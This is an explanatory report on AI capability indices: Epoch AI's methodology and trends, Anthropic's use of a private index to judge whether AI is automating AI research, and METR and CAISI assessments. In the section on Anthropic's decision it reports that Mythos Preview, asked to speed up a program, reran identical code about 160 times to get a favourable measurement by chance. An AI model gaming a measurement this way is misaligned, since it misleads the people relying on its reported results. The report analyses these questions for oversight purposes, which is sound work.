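The data contained 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so about 81% of the model-benchmark pairs had no score. Epoch AI ran five of the benchmarks itself, under consistent conditions. The other scores came from outside sources, which often gave models different tools and instructions. When a model had several scores on a benchmark under different conditions, Ho and colleagues used the highest. They left out systems built for one particular benchmark, because these would have made the underlying model look more capable than it was.

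They also dropped every model with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. Models with many scores link the benchmarks, and a model with only a few can get a strange rating from one unusual result. When they relaxed this rule, most ratings stayed about the same, but there were more outliers.

Ho and colleagues then fitted the capabilities, difficulties and slopes by minimising the squared differences between predicted and actual scores. A small penalty on large parameter values, called regularisation, served as a prior. To fix the zero and the unit, they gave WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.81 and GPT-5 2.65. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 20 points apart on the published index, so one unit in the paper equals about 24 index points.

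With the zero and unit fixed, the statistical model had 253 free parameters, about one for every five scores, and explained 86% of the variation in the scores. A version that replaced the S-shaped curves with straight lines that stop at 0% and 100% explained 87% and did about as well on held-out data. These results support the idea that one number per AI model captures most of what benchmarks measure, but they do not show which shape of curve is right.

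### Benchmarks that are still too hard

Many of the newest benchmarks were so hard that few models had done well on them, and Ho and colleagues thought the fit probably overestimated their difficulty. Low scores alone cannot separate a benchmark's difficulty from its slope. Suppose the best model has 160 points and scores 2% on a new benchmark. The benchmark's difficulty is 179 if its slope is the same as ARC-AGI's and 209 if its slope is the same as WeirdML's, a difference of 30 points, or about two years of progress at the recent rate.

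This affects the capability ratings less, because they depend mainly on benchmarks where a model scores in the middle of the range. But predicting when models will master a new set of tasks requires an estimate of the tasks' difficulty. Most scores on Cybench, a benchmark of hacking problems, were low, so the paper's estimate of its difficulty is a poor basis for predicting when models would solve it.

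### Misfits by developer

Ho and colleagues found that predicted scores explained an average of 71% of the variation in actual scores on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. The errors followed a pattern, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 doing better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix bugs in real software, and Gemini 2.0 Flash doing worse. On GeoBench, which tests whether models can tell where a picture was taken, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse.

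Ho and colleagues took this as weak evidence that Anthropic had concentrated on code and Google DeepMind on tasks with images. The ranking of the two companies' models depends partly on how many coding and vision benchmarks the index contains. Epoch AI also warns that a highly specialised model can score low despite being very capable in its field. This is a serious problem when assessing dangerous capabilities, because a model that was excellent at finding software flaws but mediocre at most other things would look harmless.

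The overall trend was less sensitive to the choice of benchmarks. Ho and colleagues refitted the model 100 times, each time dropping a random part of the benchmarks. The median rate of progress was 0.54 units a year, almost the same as with all the benchmarks, and 95% of the results lay between 0.43 and 0.64. However, this shows only that the estimated rate does not depend on a few of their benchmarks. If all the benchmarks favour the skills that developers work on most, every random selection will too.

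They looked for this problem by dividing recent benchmarks into nine on which a leading developer had reported a score and ten on which none had. Models rated 0.12 units higher on the first group, or about two and a half months of progress. Random divisions of the benchmarks often produced a difference as large, so the result was not statistically significant. With only 19 benchmarks, the test could easily have missed a real effect. Epoch AI says there is some evidence that developers of open-weight models optimise for benchmarks more aggressively, which would make these models look closer to the best closed ones than they are. To limit the effect of selective reporting, it adds its own test results and those of independent leaderboards, which appear whether or not a model does well.

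Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model with 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does as well on mathematics benchmarks as a typical model with a general score of 160. The cyber index uses many benchmarks that the general one leaves out, so it can rate models that lack enough results for a general score. These indices would reveal a model that was unusually good at cyberattacks. But Epoch AI scales each of them to the same level as the general index, so they cannot show whether AI as a whole is further along in cybersecurity than in mathematics. A model needs informative scores on only two benchmarks to get a rating in a field, and two benchmarks can cover a field very unevenly.

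### Converting points into time horizons

A capability of 2.65, or 150 points, has no obvious meaning. Ho and colleagues suggested two ways to interpret such numbers. One is to compare a gap with a familiar one, such as the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. The other is to convert capability into METR's time horizons. They fitted a straight line relating capability to the logarithm of the time horizon, using about 60% of the models that METR had tested, and checked it on the rest. The result was

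time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

For GPT-5, this formula gives a horizon of about three hours, between METR's figures from its original and revised tasks. By this formula, the horizon doubles with every 0.19 units of capability, or about 4.5 points.

Capability explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon (R² = 0.85). Ho and colleagues did the same analysis with individual benchmarks. Only 18 of the 38 benchmarks had enough models in common with METR's data, and their median R² was 0.62. GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, had an R² of 0.75. FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, had an R² of 0.97, but this was based on only about ten models.

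Newer models have both higher capability scores and longer time horizons, so the two measures would correlate even if they had little else in common. Comparing models of similar age is a harder test of whether capability explains differences in horizon. In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 both scored 150, but METR estimated their horizons at 3.6 and 5.3 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 155, for which the formula predicts about 6.5 hours. METR's main estimate was 12 hours, or under eight with its correction for errors in the human timings. The index is a reasonable guide to a model's time horizon to within a factor of about two, but it cannot show which of two similar models can handle longer tasks.

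### How fast capability grew

Ho and colleagues measured the trend using only models that were the most capable when released. The capability of these models grew by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). That is about 13 points on the published scale, and corresponds to a time horizon that doubles about every four months. The top ten models, which included models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, were within about 0.2 units of each other, so these companies were probably only months apart.

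The fitting procedure does not use release dates or the amount of computing power that went into each model. The steady rise therefore comes from the scores rather than from an assumption that capability grows in a straight line.

Ho and colleagues extended the line by three years and got a capability of about 4.4 in October 2028, which they converted into a time horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. These weeks count all 24 hours of every day, so 17 of them equal well over a year of work for someone who works 40 hours a week. The forecast assumes that progress continues at the same pace. Ho and colleagues noted that slower growth in computing power could slow progress and that AI systems that help with AI research could speed it up. A similar forecast made in September 2024 would have been slightly too low a year later, because developers had since introduced reasoning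 models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

The ratings put the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 at about 1 unit and the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 at 0.6, although many people found the later step less impressive. Ho and colleagues offered two explanations. OpenAI released several notable models between GPT-4 and GPT-5, so users saw the improvement gradually. Also, few models from before 2023 had been tested on enough benchmarks for a reliable rating. Including those early models lowered the trend to 0.42 units a year.

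They then asked how much of the progress came from better methods rather than more computing power. For models trained in the same way at different sizes, they assumed that

capability = k × ln(training computation) + b

Across three families of Meta's Llama models, k averaged 0.168, so doubling the computation adds about 0.12 units. The best models also gained about 0.3 units a year in b, which measures the quality of the method. Raising e to the power of 0.3/k gives about six, which means developers needed about six times less computation each year to reach the same capability. But k varied between families, from 0.12 to 0.20, and because it sits inside an exponent, a trend that looks precise on the capability scale can give a very imprecise estimate of the reduction in computation. The estimates for single families ran from a factor of 4 to a factor of 20, or from 1 to 50 when the uncertainty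 within each family was included.

### A test for acceleration

If AI systems start to automate AI research, progress might suddenly speed up. Ho and colleagues tested whether their method would detect such an acceleration. They simulated models whose capability grew at a steady rate until a chosen date and then two, four or eight times as fast, while the difficulty of new benchmarks kept rising at the old rate. Each simulated model was scored on a quarter of the benchmarks. The researchers estimated the capabilities from the scores alone, then fitted two joined straight lines to the estimates for the best models, with the fit also determining where the lines met. They counted an acceleration as detected if the slope ratio, which is the slope of the second line divided by that of the first, passed a threshold.

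With moderate noise and all models speeding up together, the test detected a doubling in the pace of progress within two to three months. Detection took about four times as long when noise rose from half the baseline to four times the baseline. The test detected larger accelerations hardly any sooner than a doubling.

The test is prone to false alarms. On artificial data with no acceleration, it reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the period covered. If someone initially put the chance of a real acceleration at 10%, an alarm should raise that estimate to only 23%, even if the test never missed a real one. Ho and colleagues therefore recommended using the test alongside other evidence, as a prompt for further investigation. The simulation also favoured the method, because the researchers generated the artificial scores with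 the same formula they then fitted to them.

On the real data, the lines met in April 2024. Capability grew by 0.352 units a year before that date and by 0.689 afterwards. The slope ratio of 1.95 was just below the threshold of 2 that Ho and colleagues had set. METR's horizons showed a similar change in 2024, when their doubling time fell from seven months to four, a ratio of 1.75.

The date is odd because the first reasoning models came out five months later, in September 2024. This may be because the fit uses two joined lines, which can bend but cannot jump. If capability jumped that September, the best-fitting bend would come somewhat earlier.

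Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) returned to the question with a better test. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of the data, checked how well each predicted the models released over the next six months, and repeated this as the data grew. For the index, two lines predicted best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. The results were the same for METR's time horizons and a new index of mathematics results. Several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so the evidence for faster progress is stronger than the evidence for any exact rate.

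A fourth measure, built from WeirdML's results, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggested that developers had not trained reasoning models for such conditions. WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before the reasoning models, so the analysis might have missed a change. The three measures that accelerated consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can easily use those checks in training. Progress on work that is harder to check may not have accelerated as much.

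### How the published index differs

The published index keeps the formula but, according to Epoch AI, now uses Bayesian fitting, which combines prior assumptions with the data and returns a range of plausible values for every parameter. A model's ECI is the average of its range, and the 90% interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. The index had 41 benchmarks by mid-2026, compared with 38 in the paper.

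Least squares treats a miss of 5 percentage points as equally surprising whether the predicted score is 50% or 95%. The new fit expects scores to vary less near 0% and 100%:

standard deviation = 2s × √(p(1 − p))

Here p is the predicted score and s is the noise, which the fit estimates separately for each benchmark. If s is 0.1, a score should typically fall within 10 points of a prediction of 50%, but within about 4 points of a prediction of 95%. High and low scores are therefore more informative than they were with least squares. A score near 95% gives roughly a fifth as much information about capability as one near 50%, up from about a twenty-fifth.

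With s at 0.1, scores vary as much as they would on a test of 25 independent questions, however many questions the benchmark has. This is sensible for a benchmark like MMLU. Its 16,000 questions make the average very precise, but a model can still score above or below what its general capability would suggest, and adding more questions of the same kind would not change that.

The priors on capability and difficulty are wide and flat, so they have little influence. For slopes and noise levels, the fit estimates the spread of the priors from all the benchmarks together. The estimated slope of a new benchmark with few informative scores therefore stays near the typical one, which makes an extreme difficulty estimate less likely. The true slope is still unknown, and the difficulty should have a wide interval until models begin to pass more of the tasks.

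Epoch AI now includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, after adjustment for each benchmark's range. The index then uses all of a qualifying model's scores, including those outside these limits. The rule prevents ratings based mostly on saturated benchmarks, but Epoch AI needs a steady supply of harder ones because a model that scored above 90% on nearly every benchmark could not be included.

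### Where the scores stand

The table shows some of the scores Epoch AI used in its September 2026 study of the trend. Epoch AI calculated the study's intervals by refitting the index to 500 resampled versions of the data.

| Model | Released | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | fixed |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
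| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 149.6 | 148.6 to 150.8 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0 to 157.2 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |

Epoch AI fixes the scores of the two reference models, so those scores have no uncertainty. The other intervals describe a model's position relative to these two, and they tend to be wider the further the model is from them. The interval is about 2 points wide for GPT-5.1 and more than 6 for Fable 5. Fable 5's lead of less than a point over GPT-5.5 Pro is therefore weak evidence that it was more capable.

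Since September 2024, the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year. At that rate, it takes about 17 months to rise by the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score and GPT-5's. Models without reasoning had improved by only 6 points a year, and the trend line for reasoning models started almost 5 points above theirs.

Epoch AI projected a frontier score of 168 for 12 November 2026, with a 90% interval of 164.5 to 174.1. Fable 5.2 came out that week with a score of 174, five points above the previous record, held by GPT-6 Astra. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 169, a five-point lead would raise a score from 50% to 74% if the benchmark had ARC-AGI's slope, and to 60% if it had WeirdML's. Fable 5.2 was about five months ahead of the trend line but just inside the interval. A single model at the edge of a 90% interval is not much evidence of a new acceleration, since one model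 in twenty should land above the interval even if the trend has not changed.

Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored about the same on Arena's text leaderboard, but they are about 19 points apart on the index, nearly the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5. A gap this large is evidence that their similar Arena scores don't reflect a lack of progress.

Because the index is a joint fit, published scores can also change later. Epoch AI gave Gemini 3 Pro a score of 153.99 in an earlier version of the index, but its score was 153.06 in the September data. When Fable 5 took the lead in June 2026, ProPakistani reported scores of 161 for Fable 5 and 160 for GPT-5.5 Pro. By September both had risen by about 1.5 points, and the gap between them had hardly changed. These shifts are smaller than the intervals, but 1.5 points is more than a month of progress. A trend should therefore use scores from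 a single version of the index, because a chart of scores as first announced would mix changes in the models with changes in the fit.

The early scores are the least certain. When Epoch AI extended the index back to December 2021, it found growth of about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards, but it advised caution about any estimate from before 2023. The ratio of these growth rates depends as much on the earlier rate as on the later one, so errors in the scores of a few old models can change how much progress appears to have accelerated.

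### Human experts on the scale

An evaluator could try to place human experts on the same scale by treating each person as one more model. Given a score on a benchmark of known difficulty and slope, the formula can be turned round:

capability = difficulty + log-odds of the score / slope

The fitted difficulties describe what is hard for AI models, not for people. Suppose a person scores 90% on ARC-AGI, which implies a capability of 156, and 20% on WeirdML, which implies 128. A gap this large would be extraordinary for an AI model, but it is plausible for someone who is good at puzzles and has never trained a neural network.

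Experts make the problem worse. A chemist may do very well on chemistry questions and poorly on advanced mathematics, so the index would give the chemist a low general score, as it does with specialised models. The evaluator could instead combine a chemist's results in chemistry with a mathematician's in mathematics, which would produce a much higher score, but for a team rather than any one person. Whether AI has passed human experts on this scale would therefore depend on which method the evaluator chose.

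Comparing people and models on the same work avoids the conversion. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work and judged the results by the standard Epoch expects of an employee. None met that standard, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on the index.

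## Anthropic's capability index and the question of automated AI research

In April 2026, Anthropic used a rating of this kind in a safety decision about its new model, Claude Mythos Preview. Under its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic had to judge whether the model could automate AI research. The model's *System Card* (2026), a document of test results, introduced a private version of the Epoch Capabilities Index and a slope ratio adapted from Ho and colleagues.

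### The threshold

Under the policy, a model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated research dramatically speeds up AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. Anthropic worries about a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, and it wants the threshold to trigger early in such a loop.

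Only acceleration caused by AI counts toward the threshold. More staff or computing power can also speed up progress, and a capability index would rise in the same way. Anthropic therefore used its index mainly to rule out that the threshold had been reached, because if progress has not accelerated at all, AI has presumably not accelerated it.

This reasoning has a gap, because the trend could also stay straight if progress from human work alone were slowing down and AI made up the difference. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published that September, described something similar. Anthropic believed that its own use of recent models had been a key factor in maintaining the current rate of progress.

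Before Mythos Preview, Anthropic had relied on a set of automated research tasks. A model that failed them probably lacked the skills to speed up research much. But Mythos Preview passed nearly all of them. On one task it made code run 399 times as fast, and Anthropic considered a 300-fold speedup equivalent to 40 hours of human work. Anthropic could no longer use the tasks to show that a model fell short, so it turned to the trend.

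### A scale built mostly from private tests

Anthropic started from Epoch AI's program and data and added its own results. The combined set covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. A model that can run with or without step-by-step reasoning counts as two. Claude 3.5 Sonnet again has a score of 130, but the scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's because only a few models and benchmarks link the public results to the private ones.

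Private benchmarks have an advantage because other developers cannot train on them and nobody can choose which scores to publish after seeing them. However, outsiders cannot repeat the calculation or check whether the internal tests favour skills that Anthropic has worked on.

Most of the benchmarks were also too easy for Mythos Preview, which made its score uncertain. To estimate that uncertainty, Anthropic refitted the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks, and reported the range that contained 95% of the results.

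These error bars are probably too narrow. Any two of the refits share most of their benchmarks, so they differ less than two fresh sets of benchmarks would. Suppose the score were a simple average over n independent benchmarks whose results have variance σ². The usual variance of such an average is σ²/n, but averages of random 80% subsets vary around the full average by only

σ²/(0.8n) − σ²/n = 0.25σ²/n

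The standard deviation is therefore half what it should be. The index is not a simple average, but unless Anthropic widened the intervals afterwards, the uncertainty from the choice of benchmarks could be about twice as large as they show.

### One point above the line

To measure acceleration, Anthropic kept only those of its models that had scored higher than all its earlier ones, and fitted two straight lines to their scores over time. It set the point where the lines met at each of the three models before Mythos Preview in turn, whereas Ho and colleagues had estimated it from the data. The slope of the later line was between 1.86 and 4.3 times that of the earlier one.

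The range is so wide because the bend depends mostly on a single model at the end of the series. In the system card for its next model, Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic put the trend up to Claude Opus 4.6 at about 13.6 points a year, with Mythos Preview about 5.8 points above that line. If the second line runs straight from a breakpoint on the old trend to the last model, the slope ratio is

1 + height above the old line / (old rate × time since the breakpoint)

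The table applies this formula to Anthropic's two figures. The last column shows the ratio if Mythos Preview's true score were 3 points lower.

| Time since the breakpoint | Gain expected from the old trend | Actual gain | Slope ratio | Ratio with a score 3 points lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 2.3 | 8.1 | 3.6 | 2.2 |
| 4 months | 4.5 | 10.3 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| 6 months | 6.8 | 12.6 | 1.9 | 1.4 |

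The models are the same in every row. The slope is steeper when the same 5.8 points are spread over two months than when they are spread over six. Errors in the last score also matter most when the breakpoint is recent. Anthropic's actual fit also had to pass near any models between the breakpoint and Mythos Preview, so its ratios differ somewhat from these.

A single point also isn't enough to distinguish a faster pace from a one-time jump. If progress had become 3.6 times as fast, the best model six months later should score about 24 points higher, compared with about 7 points higher if Mythos Preview was a one-time jump. Anthropic acknowledged that it did not know whether the new trend would continue.

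Anthropic did test the result in other ways, by removing families of benchmarks and groups of models, and by refitting the whole index at each past release date with only the data available then. The refitting is useful because a method that often gives false alarms, as Ho and colleagues' method did in simulations, might have reported a bend at nearly every release. Anthropic described the slope ratio as relatively stable when it removed data, but concluded that the size of the bend varied significantly with the dataset and the method. Its greatest uncertainty was the choice of benchmarks, because another reasonable selection could give more or less weight to what Mythos Preview did well.

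### Why Anthropic did not attribute the bend to AI

Anthropic accepted that its progress had probably sped up, but gave four reasons for concluding that AI had not doubled it.

Anthropic's most direct argument about the cause of the bend was that the gains it could identify came from human research. The people involved told Anthropic in interviews that they had made the advances without significant help from the AI models of the time. Anthropic kept the details secret for commercial reasons but shared more of them with external reviewers. Other outsiders have to take the claim on trust.

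The second reason is about timing, and anyone can check it. Mythos Preview's score reflects the work that went into building it, so any help from AI came from earlier models. The score therefore can't show how much Mythos Preview will speed up the development of its successors. This is correct, but it means the index could not rule out such a speedup either. By the time a speedup caused by Mythos Preview appeared in the scores, Anthropic would have been using the model for months.

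The third reason was that more productive researchers do not speed up progress in proportion, partly because they need computing power to test their ideas. Technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic calculated that this less than doubled the overall pace of progress, and that doubling it would require a productivity gain about ten times as large. If the pace of progress grows as a fixed power of productivity, a fourfold gain makes it only about 1.3 times as fast. Outsiders can follow this argument, but Anthropic did not publish the estimates behind it. METR, which tested Mythos 5.1 before its release, suspected that the staff had overestimated their gains, which would strengthen Anthropic's case.

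Anthropic looked into early reports of major research contributions by Mythos Preview and found that the contributions were smaller than first reported. Some apparent discoveries turned out to be the model reliably carrying out a person's plan. Outsiders cannot check these cases. Anthropic noted that it had followed up only on positive claims, so it could have missed contributions that nobody reported.

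In its decision, Anthropic gave the most weight to its daily use of the model, rather than to the index or any of these reasons. In that use, the model did not seem close to replacing Anthropic's researchers, especially senior ones. Once, when asked to speed up a program, Mythos Preview ran about 160 further experiments, mostly repeating identical code to get a favorable measurement by chance. Of 18 staff members surveyed, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it an even chance of doing so after three more months of work on its tools.

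This evidence mainly concerns whether AI can replace researchers. Anthropic connected it to the pace of progress by arguing that a model that couldn't do most of a senior researcher's job was unlikely to double that pace. The exception would be a model with extreme skills in a few key areas, which Anthropic argued its staff would notice. This argument is plausible but hard to test. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model.

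### Whether the bend lasted

Opus 4.7 scored only about 1.0 point above the old trend, well within the error bars. It came out after Mythos Preview but was less capable, so Anthropic left it out of the slope ratio. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a blog review of the model's system card, Mowshowitz took the result as further evidence that Mythos Preview was above the trend because it was a larger model. Claude Opus 4.8, released in May, was also on the old trend.

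In June Anthropic (2026) introduced Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards. METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and could not find the upper limit of the model's ability, but considered the results consistent with a roughly on-trend advance. Claude Opus 5 followed, and then Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, again one model in two versions. The table shows these models' scores on Anthropic's index, with 95% intervals, as reported in two system cards.

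| Model | Score in the Opus 5 card | Score in the Mythos 5.1 card |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 161.3 (157.3 to 165.4) | 159.5 (156.3 to 165.5) |
| Opus 5 | 162.1 (158.0 to 167.3) | 160.7 (157.4 to 167.1) |
| Mythos 5.1 | not yet released | 162.0 (158.2 to 169.0) |

As with Epoch AI's index, refitting changed older scores. The scores of Mythos 5 and Opus 5 fell by more than a point. Mythos 5.1's first published score was no higher than Opus 5's, but when both models were scored in the same fit, Mythos 5.1 was more than a point ahead. The interval for Mythos 5.1 extends much further above its score than below it, probably because few benchmarks were hard enough for it.

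All three models were above the old trend line, but the gap was not clearly widening. Between June and September, the score rose by 2.5 points from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1, a rate of about 11 points a year. Twice the old rate would have added about 6 points in that time. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had shifted the whole trend upwards once, without permanently raising the rate of progress. The scores fit this explanation better than a lasting acceleration, but their intervals are about ten points wide, so they can't rule out a faster pace over such a short period.

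Anthropic kept the index but used it differently in the cards for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, where it relied on each model's distance from the trend before Mythos Preview. This measure is sturdier than a slope ratio because it doesn't depend on where a second trend line begins. Anthropic also treated Opus 5 as not having advanced the frontier because its score, though nominally the highest so far, was statistically indistinguishable from Mythos 5's. Including Opus 5 would probably have lowered the slope ratio, since it came later and scored almost no higher.

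### The August risk report

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, which covered its models up to 15 July, showed how a general index can miss progress in research skills. It described an unreleased model, Model 2, that was 1.5 points ahead on the index, little more than a month of progress at the old rate. Mowshowitz pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the gain was much larger on a test of whether models could do the work of Anthropic's researchers. Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for Mythos Preview.

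In the test, CoBench, a model receives a snapshot of Anthropic's code, logs and internal messages from a past date and must find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Anthropic expects a model that could fully replace its researchers to score at least 85%. In log-odds, Model 2 scored about 0.5 higher than Mythos 5 and was still 1.2 short of 85%. Mythos 5 scored below its predecessor on this test, and Opus 5 later scored slightly above Mythos 5.1, the reverse of their order on the index. A single benchmark can also mislead, but CoBench is much closer to the work of Anthropic's researchers than an average over hundreds of tests.

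Anthropic judged the risk from automated research to be low, but it was less confident than before because its research tasks had saturated and it saw early signs of acceleration. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public report with what METR had disclosed about the private version. In the public report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2, and it considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

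METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. No available measurement is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from slightly more than 2. If a company responds only once its best estimate passes the threshold, the company could already be well past it.

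### An outside estimate of the pace

METR also spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October, interviewing staff and studying internal data. Anthropic allowed METR to publish its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that scores on Anthropic's index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analyzing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When models from all developers were included, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's older scores might be too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or that its models might be less tuned to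 benchmarks than its rivals' models.

This estimate is hard to explain by a single jump in April. A jump of 5.8 points would raise one year's gain from 13.6 points to 19.4, or 1.4 times the old rate. Fitting a line through the jump could give a somewhat higher ratio, but probably not 1.9. METR also had newer evidence than Anthropic's September card used, including data on unreleased models. The evidence for sustained acceleration was stronger in November than in September, although the wide range of ratios leaves the size of the acceleration unclear.

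METR attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI but stressed that this was a guess. It thought other factors had probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the change. If AI caused 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9, it sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7, which is below Anthropic's threshold. The same calculation at the top of the interval gives 2.4, which is above the threshold, so whether the speedup exceeds the threshold depends as much on the guess about AI's share as on the index.

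Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 days later and again concluded that its model had not crossed the threshold. The new system card still included the index. METR (2026) considered Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, objected to Anthropic's decision, citing METR's estimate of 1.9 and the possibility that the true figure was as high as 3. METR's doubts about full automation do not rebut this objection, because a model can cross the threshold by doubling the pace of progress without replacing every researcher.

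### Cyber ability on a general scale

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release largely because of its skill at cyberattacks, which the general index was not designed to measure. The company's usual cyber benchmark, Cybench, could not measure that skill either, because Mythos Preview had saturated it. Anthropic ran 35 of the benchmark's 40 hacking challenges, and the model solved each one in all ten attempts. Most models in Ho and colleagues' data, only a few months older, had low scores on Cybench.

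Harder tests still showed a difference. On CyberGym, which tests whether models can reproduce known flaws in real software, Mythos Preview scored 83% and Opus 4.6 scored 67%, a gap of about 0.9 in log-odds. By the time Anthropic released Opus 5, it had also dropped CyberGym because it was saturated.

In June 2026, Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence, using a version of its index modified for single fields to combine about fifteen cyber benchmarks. Most of these benchmarks test whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack, and Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend at this. The evidence on finding new flaws was less clear, so the result does not show an equal advance in every part of a cyberattack.

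On Anthropic's general index, 5.8 points above the trend equals about five months of progress. The two figures come from different scales and both are uncertain, so they do not prove that Mythos Preview's cyber skills advanced faster than its general ability. Neither figure describes what the model could do. Opus 4.6 produced working attacks on flaws in the Firefox browser only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so very reliably. Almost all of Mythos Preview's successes, however, used the same two flaws.

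Later models are clearer evidence that the general index cannot replace a cyber rating. Anthropic gave Opus 5 and Mythos 5 almost the same general score, with Opus 5 slightly ahead. It also ran ExploitBench, which uses 41 flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Mythos 5 built 132 attacks that gave it full control over what the software executed, Opus 5 built 99, and Opus 4.8 built two. Anthropic had not deliberately trained Opus 5 on cybersecurity, so it could catch up with Mythos 5 in general ability and still trail it on cyber tasks.

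## The US government's scale for comparing American and Chinese models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office within the US Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), rates models from rival companies and countries on one scale. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models, as NIST explained in 2025 when CAISI reported on an earlier group of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Epoch AI mostly works with averages published by others, but CAISI runs its own tests, so it has a result for each task and can fit the 1PL model to individual tasks instead of whole benchmarks.

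### From task results to Elo points

CAISI (2026) described the method in its May evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model. The data covered 35 models and 16 benchmarks in five domains: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI fitted an ability for each model and a difficulty for each task, and reported the abilities in Elo points. It chose the 1PL model for its simplicity and "strong predictive performance", but did not report how well the alternatives predicted.

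CAISI has few models for this kind of analysis. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, warn that data from AI benchmarks often look quite different from data from human testing. An examiner may have thousands of pupils and a few dozen questions, whereas CAISI has thousands of results per model but at most 35 per task. Even if every model had a 50% chance of passing a task, the task's estimated difficulty would have a standard error of about 0.34 log-odds units, or 59 Elo points. Such errors largely cancel out over hundreds of tasks. A separate slope for each task would be much harder to estimate from 35 results, which is a practical reason to prefer the 1PL model even though slopes probably differ.

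CAISI gives equal weight to each domain, and to each benchmark within a domain. Without weights, the benchmarks with the most tasks would dominate the fit. The usual way to apply such weights is to multiply each cell's term in the log-likelihood by a weight. OTIS-AIME 2025 has 30 mathematics problems and SWE-bench Verified has 489 software tasks, so if the two benchmarks have equal weight, one mathematics problem counts as much as about 16 software tasks. Adding a second coding benchmark doesn't give coding more influence, though it would in Epoch AI's index. CAISI has to decide whether abstract puzzles deserve as much weight as cyberattacks, because the test results can't show this.

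CAISI also keeps the working conditions the same. On tasks that require an agent, every model uses the same simple scaffold and has the same budget, which is one million weighted tokens for hacking challenges and for PortBench, a private test of rewriting programs in another language, and half a million for SWE-bench Verified. The formula, from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), is

weighted tokens = output + 0.23 × unique input + 0.02 × total input

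An agent rereads its history at every step, so its total input can be many times its unique input. If it writes 300,000 tokens, receives 200,000 tokens of new material and reads 10 million tokens in all, it has used 546,000 weighted tokens.

### A 460-point lead

The table shows the results for DeepSeek V4 Pro and three American models.

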